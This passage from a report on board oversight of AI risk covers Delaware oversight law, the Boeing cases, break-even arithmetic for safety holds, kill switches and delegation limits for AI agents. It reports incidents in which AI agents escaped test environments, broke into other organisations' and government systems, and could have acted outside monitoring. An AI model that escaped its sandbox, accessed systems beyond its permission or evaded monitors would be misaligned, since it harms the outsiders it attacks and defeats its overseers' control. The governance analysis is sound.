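The case settled before trial for $237.5 million, and no court found that the directors had breached their duty. The money went to Boeing because the claim belonged to the company. Boeing also agreed to separate the jobs of chief executive and chair, to require regular safety reports to the board, and to have at least three directors with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety.

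### The second Boeing case

On January 5, 2024, a panel called a door plug blew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at about 15,000 feet. Workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and had not put them back. Eight people suffered minor injuries. Shareholders sued again, and Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, on August 13.

By then the board was behaving very differently. Directors discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the safety committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. It met within a day of the accident and visited the factory less than two weeks later. The shareholders filed 95 pages of allegations against the directors, drawn largely from the routine reports this oversight produced. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon (2026) recount in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that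 Zurn refused to treat thorough reporting as evidence of disloyalty.

The two Boeing cases suggest that a director is legally safer with safety reports than without them, provided that the board follows up on what they contain. This may reassure a director who worries that every report she requests will later look like a warning she ignored.

They also show how little the duty guarantees. After the door plug accident, the FAA's audit of Boeing listed 97 alleged breaches of the agency's rules. The board had received reports for years about poor record-keeping, including workers incorrectly certifying manufacturing steps. Managers had not solved the problem, but under Delaware law it was enough that the directors were trying.

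### What counts as a red flag

Yim, Cohen and colleagues, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, read the 2026 ruling as setting a demanding test. The directors must actually have seen the warning, and it must have pointed to more than a routine business problem. It must have made the need to act so clear that ignoring it implies they consciously disregarded their duty. It must also concern much the same misconduct as the harm that followed.

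A 2025 decision about Regions Bank was more favorable to shareholders. The court accepted that a complaint from a disgruntled former executive could be a red flag, and that several weak warnings could together count as one. The directors did address the illegal practice, but they took a year and a half to end it, apparently while looking for a way to replace the income. Yim and colleagues think the Boeing ruling marks a return to a narrower view, though they accept that the facts differed.

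The difference matters for AI because early warnings are often small and scattered. If the signals of May and June 2026 never reached OpenAI's directors, the directors cannot have consciously ignored them. Shareholders would have to argue that the company had no real reporting system, which would be difficult because its board has a safety committee, unless that committee received almost no information about safety. But since OpenAI's announcement on July 21, its directors have had every reason to know that its agents can break into another company's systems. A similar second break-in would put them in roughly the position of Boeing's directors after the Lion Air crash, and a court would look at what they had asked for in the meantime.

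### The argument that AI safety is mission-critical

No Delaware court has said that AI safety is a mission-critical risk. The argument that it is one, for some companies, has four premises:

1. Directors must try in good faith to have a board-level reporting system for risks that are central to the company.
2. A risk is central when the business depends on controlling it and a failure could seriously hurt people or break the law.
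3. At some companies, the failure of an AI system is a risk of this kind.
4. Directors cannot rely on managers to report on a central risk only when they see fit.

If all four are true, the boards of those companies need regular reports on AI safety, under a rule that each board has set itself.

*Marchand* and the 2021 Boeing ruling directly support the first and fourth premises. The second is less certain because it generalises from a few cases. People died in both the Blue Bell and Boeing cases, and both companies answered to a specialised safety regulator. Zurn mentioned that regulation when she called aircraft safety mission-critical, but she did not say whether her conclusion depended on it. The third premise is a question of fact, and the answer will differ between companies.

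The argument fits frontier developers best. They sell little except AI, just as Blue Bell sold ice cream, and they test their own models for the ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which have a stated public purpose alongside profit, but their directors still owe the duty of oversight. The second premise is the weak point because AI developers face no equivalent of the FAA, which certifies each type of aircraft before airlines can fly it. Directors could therefore argue that most AI risks are ordinary business risks.

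Another example is a Delaware company that owns hospitals and lets an AI agent read brain scans, decide which patients a doctor sees first and order further tests. If the agent misses strokes, patients may die. Patient safety is already a central risk for a hospital, so the argument for the board's duty does not depend on anything special about AI. An agent that orders clean linen at the same hospital does not raise the issue. The board probably does not need a separate AI committee, since the committee that receives reports of surgical errors can also receive reports of the agent's errors.

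The argument is weakest for a retailer with a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries, because a wrong answer annoys a customer and costs the shop a little money. But if the shop sells food and the chatbot starts telling customers which products contain nuts, a mistake could kill someone, and the chatbot becomes a food-safety risk. Meson also cites the US Federal Trade Commission's action against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain, over a facial recognition system that it had bought from outside and failed to test and monitor properly.

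Meson goes further and says that the duty "almost certainly" applies where AI makes lending or hiring decisions, sets insurance terms or handles sensitive data on a large scale. That is more confident than the cases justify. These uses can break the law and harm many people, but *Marchand* and Boeing involved deaths, and a court might not extend them so far.

### The business-risk objection

Critics of the mission-critical argument can point out that oversight claims nearly always involve a company breaking the law. In 2009, the Court of Chancery dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the bank's exposure to risky mortgages. The court said that monitoring business risk is fundamentally different from monitoring compliance with the law. Companies make money by taking risks, and a judge who knows how a risk turned out will have difficulty assessing whether it was sensible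 beforehand.

The court applied the same reasoning to cybersecurity in 2022. Hackers had used software from the company SolarWinds to get into its customers' systems, and shareholders sued the directors. The court dismissed the case, holding that directors decide for themselves how much effort to put into keeping criminals out, unless a statute or regulation requires specific precautions. The judge added that no Delaware case had yet imposed liability solely for failing to monitor business risk, although he could imagine an extreme case that would.

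Many AI failures may involve bad judgment but no breach of the law, such as when a developer releases a model too early or a bank's agent makes costly trades. The business judgment rule would give directors a strong defence if they studied the evidence before going ahead. Directors who never asked for evidence would be more exposed, but they might also win under the reasoning in the Citigroup and SolarWinds cases.

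### When an AI failure breaks the law

The objection weakens as legislatures pass laws about AI. A large frontier developer that misses SB 53's deadline for reporting a critical safety incident has broken the law, even if its appetite for risk was reasonable. Companies that deploy AI also have legal duties. New York City requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law holds employers responsible when a screening tool they bought discriminates, according to Meson. Directors who knowingly let the company skip a required audit because it would slow hiring face a much more dangerous legal claim than directors who misjudge a product.

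SB 53 may also make it easier to prove what directors knew. At Boeing, employees' complaints never reached the board. The act's reporting channel leads to the directors, so a director of a large frontier developer will find it harder to say she never heard of the problem. Under the Regions Bank approach, an employee's report through that channel could be a red flag. After the 2026 Boeing ruling, a court might instead see the report as a sign that the reporting system works, as long as managers were dealing with the complaint.

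However, statutes of this kind mostly require companies to publish, assess and report. A developer can do all of that on time and still release a model that hurts people. If it does, a court may still treat the release itself as a business risk.

Unauthorised computer access is different because the law already prohibits it. In the SolarWinds case, outside criminals attacked the company and its customers, so the reasoning concerns how much a company should spend to protect itself from other people's crimes. That reasoning does not fit a company whose own software breaks into someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

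Still, the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally applies only when someone accesses a computer intentionally, and it is unclear whose intention counts when an agent picks the target itself. OpenAI could say that nobody there wanted its agents to attack Hugging Face. That defense would weaken each time a developer repeated a test after learning that its agents tended to escape. Shareholders would also have to show that the directors, not only the engineers, knew about the earlier escapes.

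### Where the cases stand

Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) wrote in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* on May 14 that no Delaware court had yet decided a *Caremark* claim over a failure to oversee AI risk. No later ruling appears to have changed that by early October. The nearest case is older and concerned data more than safety. Law360 (2024) reported that the Court of Chancery had dismissed a shareholder's suit against a telecommunications company for letting its parent pool customer data to train AI, because the shareholder had not shown that asking the board to act would have been futile.

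Even outside AI, judges have had few chances to decide *Caremark* claims after a trial. An $8 billion claim against directors and officers of Meta, the owner of Facebook, went to trial on July 16, 2025. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, calls it perhaps the first *Caremark* trial involving a director of a public company. The shareholders alleged that the directors had let Facebook violate a government order on users' privacy, so their case rested on a breach of law. The parties settled the next day, so the court never ruled on whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

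The Blue Bell case got further, reaching a trial that ended in late March 2026 after more than a decade of litigation. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would probably win, although several days of testimony had raised doubts about how the company reported and monitored red flags. In January, the court also let a new case over sexual misconduct proceed against a company's directors and chief executive, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Ruling Could Encourage Toxic Culture Cleanup* (2026).

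The threat of a judgment therefore gives directors only a modest reason to take AI warnings seriously. The early stage of a case may put more legal pressure on them. Once the Boeing shareholders survived the motion to dismiss in 2021, they were entitled to collect further evidence, and the parties signed a settlement within about three months.

### Proving good faith when AI does the monitoring

Pierluigi Matera, a law professor, argues in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. He is mainly concerned with companies that use AI to watch for problems, for example by screening payments for fraud or sorting employees' complaints. The software then helps determine which warnings people see. If it misses a warning, the directors have not consciously ignored anything, and Matera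 thinks holding them liable would turn the duty of oversight into a duty of care.

But directors may learn that the monitoring itself is failing. Suppose an AI tool sorts safety complaints for the board, and after an update the number it passes on falls from 40 a month to 5, while a regulator keeps asking about the same product. No single complaint has reached the directors, but they have seen the monthly totals and the regulator's letters. If they still ask no questions, Matera would say their passivity may support a finding of bad faith. He says an alert count that stays steady without explanation may also be a sign of trouble.

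Matera does not expect directors to understand how a model works. A court would want to know whether the board understood what the system was for, whether anyone checked its performance, and who had to tell the directors when it went wrong. He also warns that a board should reconsider its reliance on experts from time to time.

The 2021 and 2026 Boeing rulings support his view that records of what a board did can decide a case. They also suggest a problem with it, since a company can produce minutes and validation reports without making its systems much safer, and a judge who looks only for bad faith may have no reason to check whether the reports were any good.

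### The UK and Australia

A breach is easier to prove under British and Australian law. Section 174 of the UK's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to use the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person in the same role, and more if they have special knowledge. Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act 2001 also requires reasonable care, but protects some business judgments that directors make in good faith and on an informed basis. In both countries, a director can breach the duty through carelessness alone, and the company's constitution cannot excuse the breach.

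The bigger difference is who can sue. British shareholders need a court's permission to continue a claim on the company's behalf, and few try. In Australia, the corporate regulator can take directors to court itself and seek fines or bans, as it did against the directors of the property group Centro over errors in its accounts. The regulator might therefore sue an Australian director who carelessly overlooked a warning about an AI agent, while a Delaware court would dismiss a claim over the same conduct before trial.

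## What the board should decide once it has been warned

Under company law, directors are expected to respond to a serious warning in good faith, but they can choose how. The decisions include who investigates, whether the system keeps running meanwhile, whom to notify, how to protect the person who gave the warning, what evidence permits a restart and whether any leader should face consequences. Managers can make most of these decisions faster and with better knowledge than directors can. The board should make the decisions in which managers would be judging themselves. It should also decide whether to restart the system after a serious stop, because by then there is time to meet and a wrong decision may be irreversible.

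### Who investigates

Managers should normally investigate, since they know the systems and can start the same day. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, the company's response teams investigate an incident's cause, scope and impact, and the published incident procedure has no step that involves the board.

Management should not run the part of an investigation that examines its own choices. Engineers can find out how an agent escaped from a test, but they are badly placed to explain why their boss let the test continue, particularly if the boss edits the report. A board can leave the technical cause to the engineers and ask an outside investigator, who reports to independent directors, to find out who knew what. It should take the whole investigation away from management if someone accuses an executive of hiding evidence, or if a failure that managers said they had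 fixed happens again.

Hiring an outside investigator achieves little if management sets the terms. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms on which Apollo Research, which tests whether models work against their developers, will spend four months inside OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its public reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms may be reasonable for a document that competitors will read, but directors who commission an investigation should set its scope themselves and receive the full version directly from the investigator.

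### Stopping the system in the meantime

Staff must be able to order an emergency stop without waiting for a meeting. On September 20, 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI found a gap in its network restrictions and reached a chatbot on the internet. According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, a monitoring system raised an alert about 12 minutes later, and a person acknowledged it about three minutes later. The training run continued for roughly two and a half hours after the alert because staff were confused about whether the monitoring system should have ended it automatically.

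OpenAI had introduced a rule for such alerts in August. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), teams that receive an alert about a likely serious breach should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule is sensible because the people who want to continue have to produce the evidence, but having it in place did not end the run in September.

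In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that makes it easier to stop research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains that every job has an identification number and that the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission to continue. Once someone withdraws permission, the model stops producing output within 35 seconds. If Control Room fails, every job loses permission. A monitoring system can also give the order to stop, which might have prevented the confusion of September 20. But the 35 seconds start only when the order arrives, and CIOL notes that OpenAI has published no independent results on how well the system works.

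The board should adopt the policy on emergency stops. It should name the people who can stop each important system on their own authority, forbid managers to punish anyone who orders a stop in good faith, and ask for proof that the procedure works. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) has useful questions for an AI developer, including whether it has tested returning all users to an earlier model within 12 hours, whether it held a live emergency drill in the past year, and whether somebody is on duty at all hours. A shop with a refund agent can manage with a duty manager who knows how to switch the agent off and someone to handle refunds by hand until it is back.

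Staff can often restrict a system instead of stopping it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused research runs that could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It then restored a more limited way of running code and reviewed each workload before letting it resume. Choices like these depend on technical detail, so management should make them. But if managers want to keep a system running despite an unresolved warning serious enough to have reached the directors, the board should decide whether to allow it.

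### The argument for acting before proof

Most warnings are unproved when the board hears them, and proof may take weeks. The argument for a hold in the meantime has five premises:

1. The harm could happen before anyone can establish whether the warning is right.
2. A hold would prevent a large part of that harm.
3. The company can lift a hold later, but it cannot undo the harm.
4. Directors should compare the expected cost of a hold with the expected loss from carrying on.
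5. The warning is likely enough to be right that the expected loss is greater.

The first premise is usually true of AI agents because they work fast. OpenAI's agents spent three days breaking into Hugging Face while nobody at the company knew. The first premise is false of a sales forecast that managers can compare with next month's figures before anyone relies on it. The second premise fails if a developer has already published its model for anyone to download, because a hold cannot stop people from using the copies.

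Critics can fairly say that the third premise is only half true, because a company that lifts a hold doesn't get back the weeks it lost or the customers who left. The board therefore has reason to count these losses in full when it considers a hold. As for the fourth, a hold does not punish a product or the team behind it, though some directors may feel that acting on an unproved allegation is unfair to them. Food companies similarly recall products after one suspicious sample, without finding the factory manager guilty.

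The fifth premise depends on a number, and directors can work out roughly how high it needs to be.

### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that the warning is right and L the loss that would follow if it is right and nobody acts. Let f be the share of that loss a hold would prevent, and C the cost of the hold. A hold prevents an expected loss of p × f × L, so it is worth ordering when this is more than C. The break-even probability is therefore

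p* = C / (f × L).

Suppose a hold costs $20 million, the loss would be $1 billion and the hold would prevent 80% of it. Then

p* = 20 / (0.8 × 1,000) = 0.025, or 2.5%.

The board should order the hold if it thinks the warning has more than a 1 in 40 chance of being right, even if it believes the warning is probably false.

The formula compares a hold with doing nothing, but a restriction may be better than either. Suppose managers could cut off the system's internet access for $4 million and prevent 60% of the loss. The restriction is worth its cost if the probability is above 4 / (0.6 × 1,000), or about 0.7%. A full hold costs $16 million more and prevents another 20% of the loss, so it is worth the extra cost only if the probability is above 16 / (0.2 × 1,000), or 8%. The board should prefer the restriction when the probability is between 0.7% and 8%.

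Directors are rarely sure of L, and relying on the most likely figure can mislead them badly. Suppose that, if the warning is right, there is a 70% chance of a $100 million loss, a 25% chance of a $1 billion loss and a 5% chance of a $20 billion loss. The break-even probability is 25% using the most likely loss, but 1.9% using the average loss of 70 + 250 + 1,000 = $1,320 million. The $20 billion outcome accounts for three-quarters of that average. A board should therefore ask managers for the range of possible losses, not only their best guess.

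The answer also depends on whose losses count. If the company would pay only $200 million of the original $1 billion and outsiders would bear the rest, the break-even probability is 12.5% for a board that counts only the company's losses. That board would ignore a warning with a 10% chance of being right, even though a $20 million hold would prevent an expected $80 million in losses to the company and outsiders combined. Outsiders can also lose from a hold. If customers would lose $30 million from not having the product, the total cost of the hold rises to $50 million and the break-even probability for everyone combined is 6.25%. Directors of a public benefit corporation have a clear basis for counting both the harm a hold would prevent to outsiders and the losses it would cause them. Directors of an ordinary company can argue that harming the public will eventually cost shareholders too,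 though that argument is weaker when the victims are unlikely to sue.

The calculation treats a loss that would bankrupt the company as just a larger version of one it could absorb, and it requires the board to put a dollar value on any deaths. It is also unreliable when L is enormous. If someone claims that a system could cause $1 trillion of damage, the break-even probability falls to 0.0025%, and almost any claim would justify a hold. A board should ask for a plausible account of how the harm would happen before using such a figure.

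### Whom to notify

Management should notify the people affected without waiting for directors to review the wording, because speed matters more. An organisation that learns of a break-in can change its passwords and check what is missing. The deadlines in California's SB 53 apply to reports to public authorities, so a developer also needs its own rule for telling victims.

A company may have many organisations to notify. OpenAI has told more than 100 about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). In Australia, the activity involved a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and the notice to the government came late. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions the hacking of an Australian government website only in passing and does not explain who decided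 when to tell the government. A company should give notice once it has good reason to believe that one of its systems has entered someone else's computers, even if it does not yet know how.

A board could require managers to notify the affected organisation within 24 hours of reaching that point. Managers could do this without permission, but would need an independent director's consent for any delay. Some delays are justified, such as those requested by the police, but wanting to finish a press release first is not a good reason to wait.

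### Protecting the person who warned

Management should handle the day-to-day protection of the person who gave the warning, unless the warning criticises senior managers. In that case, an independent director should be the person's contact and decide who may learn their name. The director could also check after six and twelve months whether the person's pay, duties or access to systems have changed, since a company can retaliate without dismissing anyone.

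The board should protect staff who raise a warning, even if it turns out to be wrong. At a break-even probability of 2.5%, a board should act on many warnings that prove false, and it won't hear them if staff are protected only when they are right. The protection need not cover someone who knowingly invents evidence.

### What evidence permits a restart

Many people should be able to stop a system, but only a few should be able to restart it after a serious warning. A mistaken stop usually means losing some money and a few days, while a mistaken restart can cause the harm that the stop prevented. Managers can restart the shop's refund agent after a one-hour fault, but the board should decide whether to restart it if it has leaked 10,000 customers' addresses.

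Newsday's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That condition depends on the confidence of people who want to resume work. The steps OpenAI took before training resumed on October 1 were more convincing. BNN Bloomberg reports that it barred internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the previously unknown flaws they found.

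Directors should still have asked who had checked OpenAI's repairs. In October, the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, found during a pilot review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of them to take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

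Before a restart, a board should see an explanation of the cause, the results of tests by people who tried to defeat the repair, the results of a search for the same fault elsewhere, and the written views of anyone who still objects. It should decide what counts as passing before the tests begin. Even if 300 independent escape attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be about 1%, and at that rate a test with 1,200 agents might have 12 escapes.

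OpenAI is moving towards written evidence of this kind. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for success. Raj reports that by November, every research job that used agents needed an approved safety case, a written argument that the job is safe enough to run. A board should ask who approves these documents and whether that person can refuse.

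### Consequences for leaders

Only the board can discipline or dismiss the chief executive, so it cannot delegate that decision. It should also approve the consequences for any other executive whom the chief executive may want to protect or blame. Managers can decide the consequences for everyone else.

Concealing a warning is much worse than misjudging one. A manager who examined an alert, wrote down why it seemed harmless and turned out to be wrong may need training or a different job, but one who deleted the alert should probably leave the company. If the board treats both alike, managers will learn to write less down. The board can take someone off the case during the investigation, but it should wait for the findings before deciding anything permanent.

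Responsibility may also lie with whoever set the priorities. In November, California sued OpenAI. ITPro quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as calling the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control" and blaming a culture that put growth and fast development ahead of safety. No court has tested these allegations. If they are true, it would be unfair to punish only the people on duty that night. Directors should also review their own decisions on pay. An executive who loses a bonus when a safety hold delays a launch has a personal reason to oppose the hold. The pay committee can remove that reason by not counting such delays when it calculates bonuses.

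### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic made several decisions in 2026 that show how companies handle these questions in practice.

| Decision | Trigger | Who explained it publicly | Duration | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release (announced August 18) | The Hugging Face incident, and early evidence that the Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities | Sam Altman, chief executive | Two weeks | Stronger research environments and wider monitoring |
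| OpenAI held its largest planned training run | The same | OpenAI | Until August 28 | More evidence from smaller runs |
| Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations (announced August 31) | Its models had broken into three organisations during faulty tests | Anthropic | Several weeks for the riskier training it also paused | Unclear from public reporting |
| OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models (September) | An agent in training reached the internet | OpenAI | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
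| OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra (September 28) | Researchers' concerns about unauthorised behaviour | Saachi Jain, head of safety systems | Open-ended when announced | Meeting OpenAI's safety bar |
| Anthropic delayed pretraining its next flagship model (November 30) | No incident, but a wish for stronger safeguards | Dario Amodei, chief executive | At least six weeks | Enough progress on security |

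EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that Altman said the August pause followed from OpenAI's commitment to step in when its models' abilities outran its safety work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, and that company policy required a pause once a model reached the "Critical" threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is worded more loosely. It requires OpenAI to have safeguards at that threshold that sufficiently reduce the risks during development, so managers could argue that the safeguards are good enough to continue.

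OpenAI restarted the largest training run on August 28, according to its post *Path to Astra*. Less than four weeks later, the agent in training reached the internet, and OpenAI paused again. This was the second pause in three months, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. The checks before the August restart had missed a way for the agent to get out, and a board would want to know why before approving another restart. The September incident doesn't prove that the August restart was a mistake, since the escape was brief and OpenAI detected it within minutes.

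OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain told the Associated Press, in a report Newsday carried, that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the model's unauthorised behaviour. The warning came from OpenAI's own researchers and reached someone with the power to hold the model back, and OpenAI acted on it before any customer had the model.

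Anthropic announced its August halt in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The company's November delay affects pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continue, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress on security by January. The delay is the clearest example of a company acting without an incident to prompt it.

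Executives spoke publicly for all these decisions. The accounts of OpenAI's restart in BNN Bloomberg and of the delayed release in Newsday do not mention the board. Directors may have taken part in private, but under OpenAI's framework its leadership makes such decisions and the board's safety committee oversees them.

On November 18, OpenAI gave its fullest account so far in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The company said the September halt lasted 11 days and conceded that it could not rely on isolation alone to contain capable models. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and accepts that requiring safety cases will slow its releases. Models deployed internally can still reach much of the internet, the company's code and its staff's messages, so OpenAI relies more on monitoring for those models.

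### False alarms, meddling and holds that never end

At a break-even probability of 2.5%, 39 of every 40 holds would prevent no loss. Holding the system for each of 40 such warnings in a year would cost $800 million and prevent $800 million of expected losses. Staff would soon stop believing the warnings, and the company would get little done.

The remedy is a short stop to check the warning. Suppose the $20 million hold lasts 20 days at $1 million a day, and two days are enough to tell a true warning from a false one. The company would spend $2 million on each of the 39 false warnings and $20 million on the true one, or $98 million in all, and still prevent the $800 million loss. The first two days would break even if the warning had only about a 0.26% chance of being true. Real checks are less reliable, but even a check that catches most false alarms makes early stops much cheaper. OpenAI's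 30-minute rule works in a similar way.

Directors who approve restarts may also start meddling in engineering. They should ask whether anyone independent tried to defeat a new barrier, but leave the design of the repair to the engineers, partly because directors who have chosen a repair will find it hard to judge whether it worked. The board should either accept the case for restarting or send it back with reasons.

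Some holds may never end, because nobody wants to sign the restart and take the blame if something goes wrong. The board should therefore review each hold every two weeks, with managers reporting what it has cost, what they have learned and what remains to be done. The hold should stay in place between reviews, because automatic expiry would reward managers who stall the investigation. If nobody investigates during a hold, it only postpones the harm, so f may be close to zero. The holds that OpenAI ended in 2026 lasted only weeks, which suggests that for frontier developers a premature restart is at least as great a danger as an endless hold.

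### Rivals who do not pause

Competition is the hardest objection to answer. OpenAI's pause in September put it at a competitive disadvantage, and OpenAI says it had to make such choices without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the company now cites that disadvantage as a reason for common standards. In August, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models needed no pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

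Rivals can raise C, the cost of a hold, by taking customers while it lasts, and they lower f, the share of harm it prevents, if they would release an equally dangerous product anyway. If C rises from $20 million to $60 million and f falls from 80% to 40%, the break-even probability rises from 2.5% to 15%. A board would then need considerably more evidence to justify a hold, though still far less than proof.

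The effect on f depends on the kind of danger. If a model could help criminals write malicious software, a rival's model may help them just as much. But if a company's agents are breaking out of its own tests, a hold prevents that harm whatever anyone else does. Competition was therefore a much weaker reason for OpenAI to continue the tests in July than it might be for a company to release a model when an equivalent is already on sale.

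In February 2026, Anthropic used the competition argument to justify dropping its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its precautions. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others went on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

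The reasoning is coherent, and a company that admits it will not pause alone is at least being honest, but every developer can reason the same way. If each believes it has no significant lead, none of them pauses, however strong the evidence. The managers who judge whether the lead is significant also have a strong interest in the answer. Transformer, a publication about AI, titled its account of the change *The end of voluntary pauses*. Jacob Coxon, who resigned as an Anthropic researcher in September, more broadly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "racing headlong toward a self-improving superintelligence", according to UA.News.

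Later events partly contradicted that headline. OpenAI paused twice without any agreement from its rivals, and Anthropic announced its own delay 11 days after it listed on the stock market. Neither company has disclosed what its pauses cost, so it is hard to say how much a careful developer loses to competitors. Both now argue that voluntary restraint is not enough. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters in August that it was important to build tools for coordinating the pace of development "across labs and across countries", Fortune reports. Amodei wants the US Congress to make safeguards compulsory. Critics accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that would protect it from competitors, but UA.News also cites the economist Alex Tabarrok, who replies that companies usually capture regulators slowly and out of public view.

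A single board cannot settle that dispute, but it can keep managers from weakening a pause rule just when it would apply. Only the board should be able to change the conditions for a pause, and managers who propose a change should have to tell directors which current or planned models the existing rule would stop.

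## Which decisions about deploying AI agents belong to the board

A board that meets eight times a year cannot approve every AI agent in a company that runs hundreds of them. If it instead approves a general policy, such as a rule that every agent must have "appropriate human oversight", nobody may end up making the specific decisions. Suppose a retailer's refund team switches on an agent, the IT department gives it access to the payment account at the team's request, and the software supplier chose the default spending limit. Each of them can reasonably believe that someone else decided how much the agent may pay out.

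In *IMHO*, an opinion column on the website of New Zealand's Institute of Directors, Sanatkumar (2026) describes enthusiastic teams adopting agents "in pockets" while the board hears about it later or not at all. She sits on several boards, including a bank's, but gives no figures for how common this is.

A board can avoid both problems by setting limits on agents' authority and letting managers choose agents within those limits. It then has to consider only proposals that exceed them.

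### A delegation of authority for agents

Most large companies already have a delegation of authority, a document that sets out who can make which commitments on the company's behalf. A store manager might be allowed to sign contracts worth up to $10,000, and a regional director up to $100,000. In *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026) suggest writing similar role descriptions and authority matrices for agents. They work for MinterEllison, an Australian law firm that sells advice on AI, but their suggestion fits the way boards already control spending.

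The table below is a proposal for such a document. The dollar limits are invented, and each board would have to choose its own.

| Question about the agent | Neither approval nor reporting | Management decides and reports | Strong reason for the board to decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can it reach? | Low-risk information in one system | The company's own records and accounts | Other organisations' systems, or the controls on agents |
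| How much could it lose before someone stops it? | Under $50,000 | $50,000 to $500,000 | More than $500,000 |
| Can staff undo what it does? | Yes, within a day | Mostly, at some cost | No |
| Whom can it harm? | Only the company | A few outsiders, mildly | Many outsiders, or anyone gravely |
| How fast can staff stop it? | At once | Within a time they have tested | Nobody has tested it |

Most of these questions also appear in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). IMDA asks, for example, whether an agent can only read data or can also change it, and whether anyone can reverse the change. An agent can move a meeting it booked at the wrong time, but it cannot take back an email to a customer. IMDA does not list the time it takes to stop an agent among its risk factors, although it does want companies to be able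 to take agents offline.

One answer in the right-hand column is often too little to justify a director's time. Nobody can unsend an email with the wrong delivery date, but the mistake hardly matters. Four combinations seem serious enough for a board to reserve the decision:

- The agents could lose more than the board's limit before anyone stops them.
- An agent can take an irreversible step, without a person approving it, that could gravely harm someone or affect many outsiders.
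- An agent can widen its own permissions, create other agents or switch off monitoring without a person's approval.
- An agent runs something the company cannot do without, and nobody has shown that staff can stop it and carry on.

Management can decide on any other agent that spends money, changes records or contacts outsiders, and report the decision to the board. Agents that only look things up, or write drafts for a person to check, need neither approval nor reporting, but should still be on the company's list of agents. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), which supervises the country's financial companies, makes a similar distinction. According to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*, MAS accepts basic policies for uses such as proofreading emails and summarising internal meetings.

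The limits should apply to actions, because one agent may do both trivial and dangerous things. IMDA gives the example of Dayos, a software company that uses an agent for internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent completes about 60% of requests alone, including password resets. For another 30%, it finds the problem and proposes a repair, which an engineer must approve. It does not act on the remaining 10%, such as changes to security settings.

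Dayos sells the platform behind this agent, and the case study reports savings of $121,000 a year but no error rate. Dayos also classifies a password reset as fully reversible, which is debatable because an impostor who gets the agent to reset a password may copy files, and nobody can undo that. Someone other than the team that wants the agent, such as the head of risk, should therefore check the answers.

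### How much agents can lose before someone stops them

Suppose an online retailer runs 50 refund agents. Each can make two refunds a minute of up to $400, and it takes staff 30 minutes to stop them. The maximum loss before a stop is

agents × actions per minute × value per action × minutes to stop

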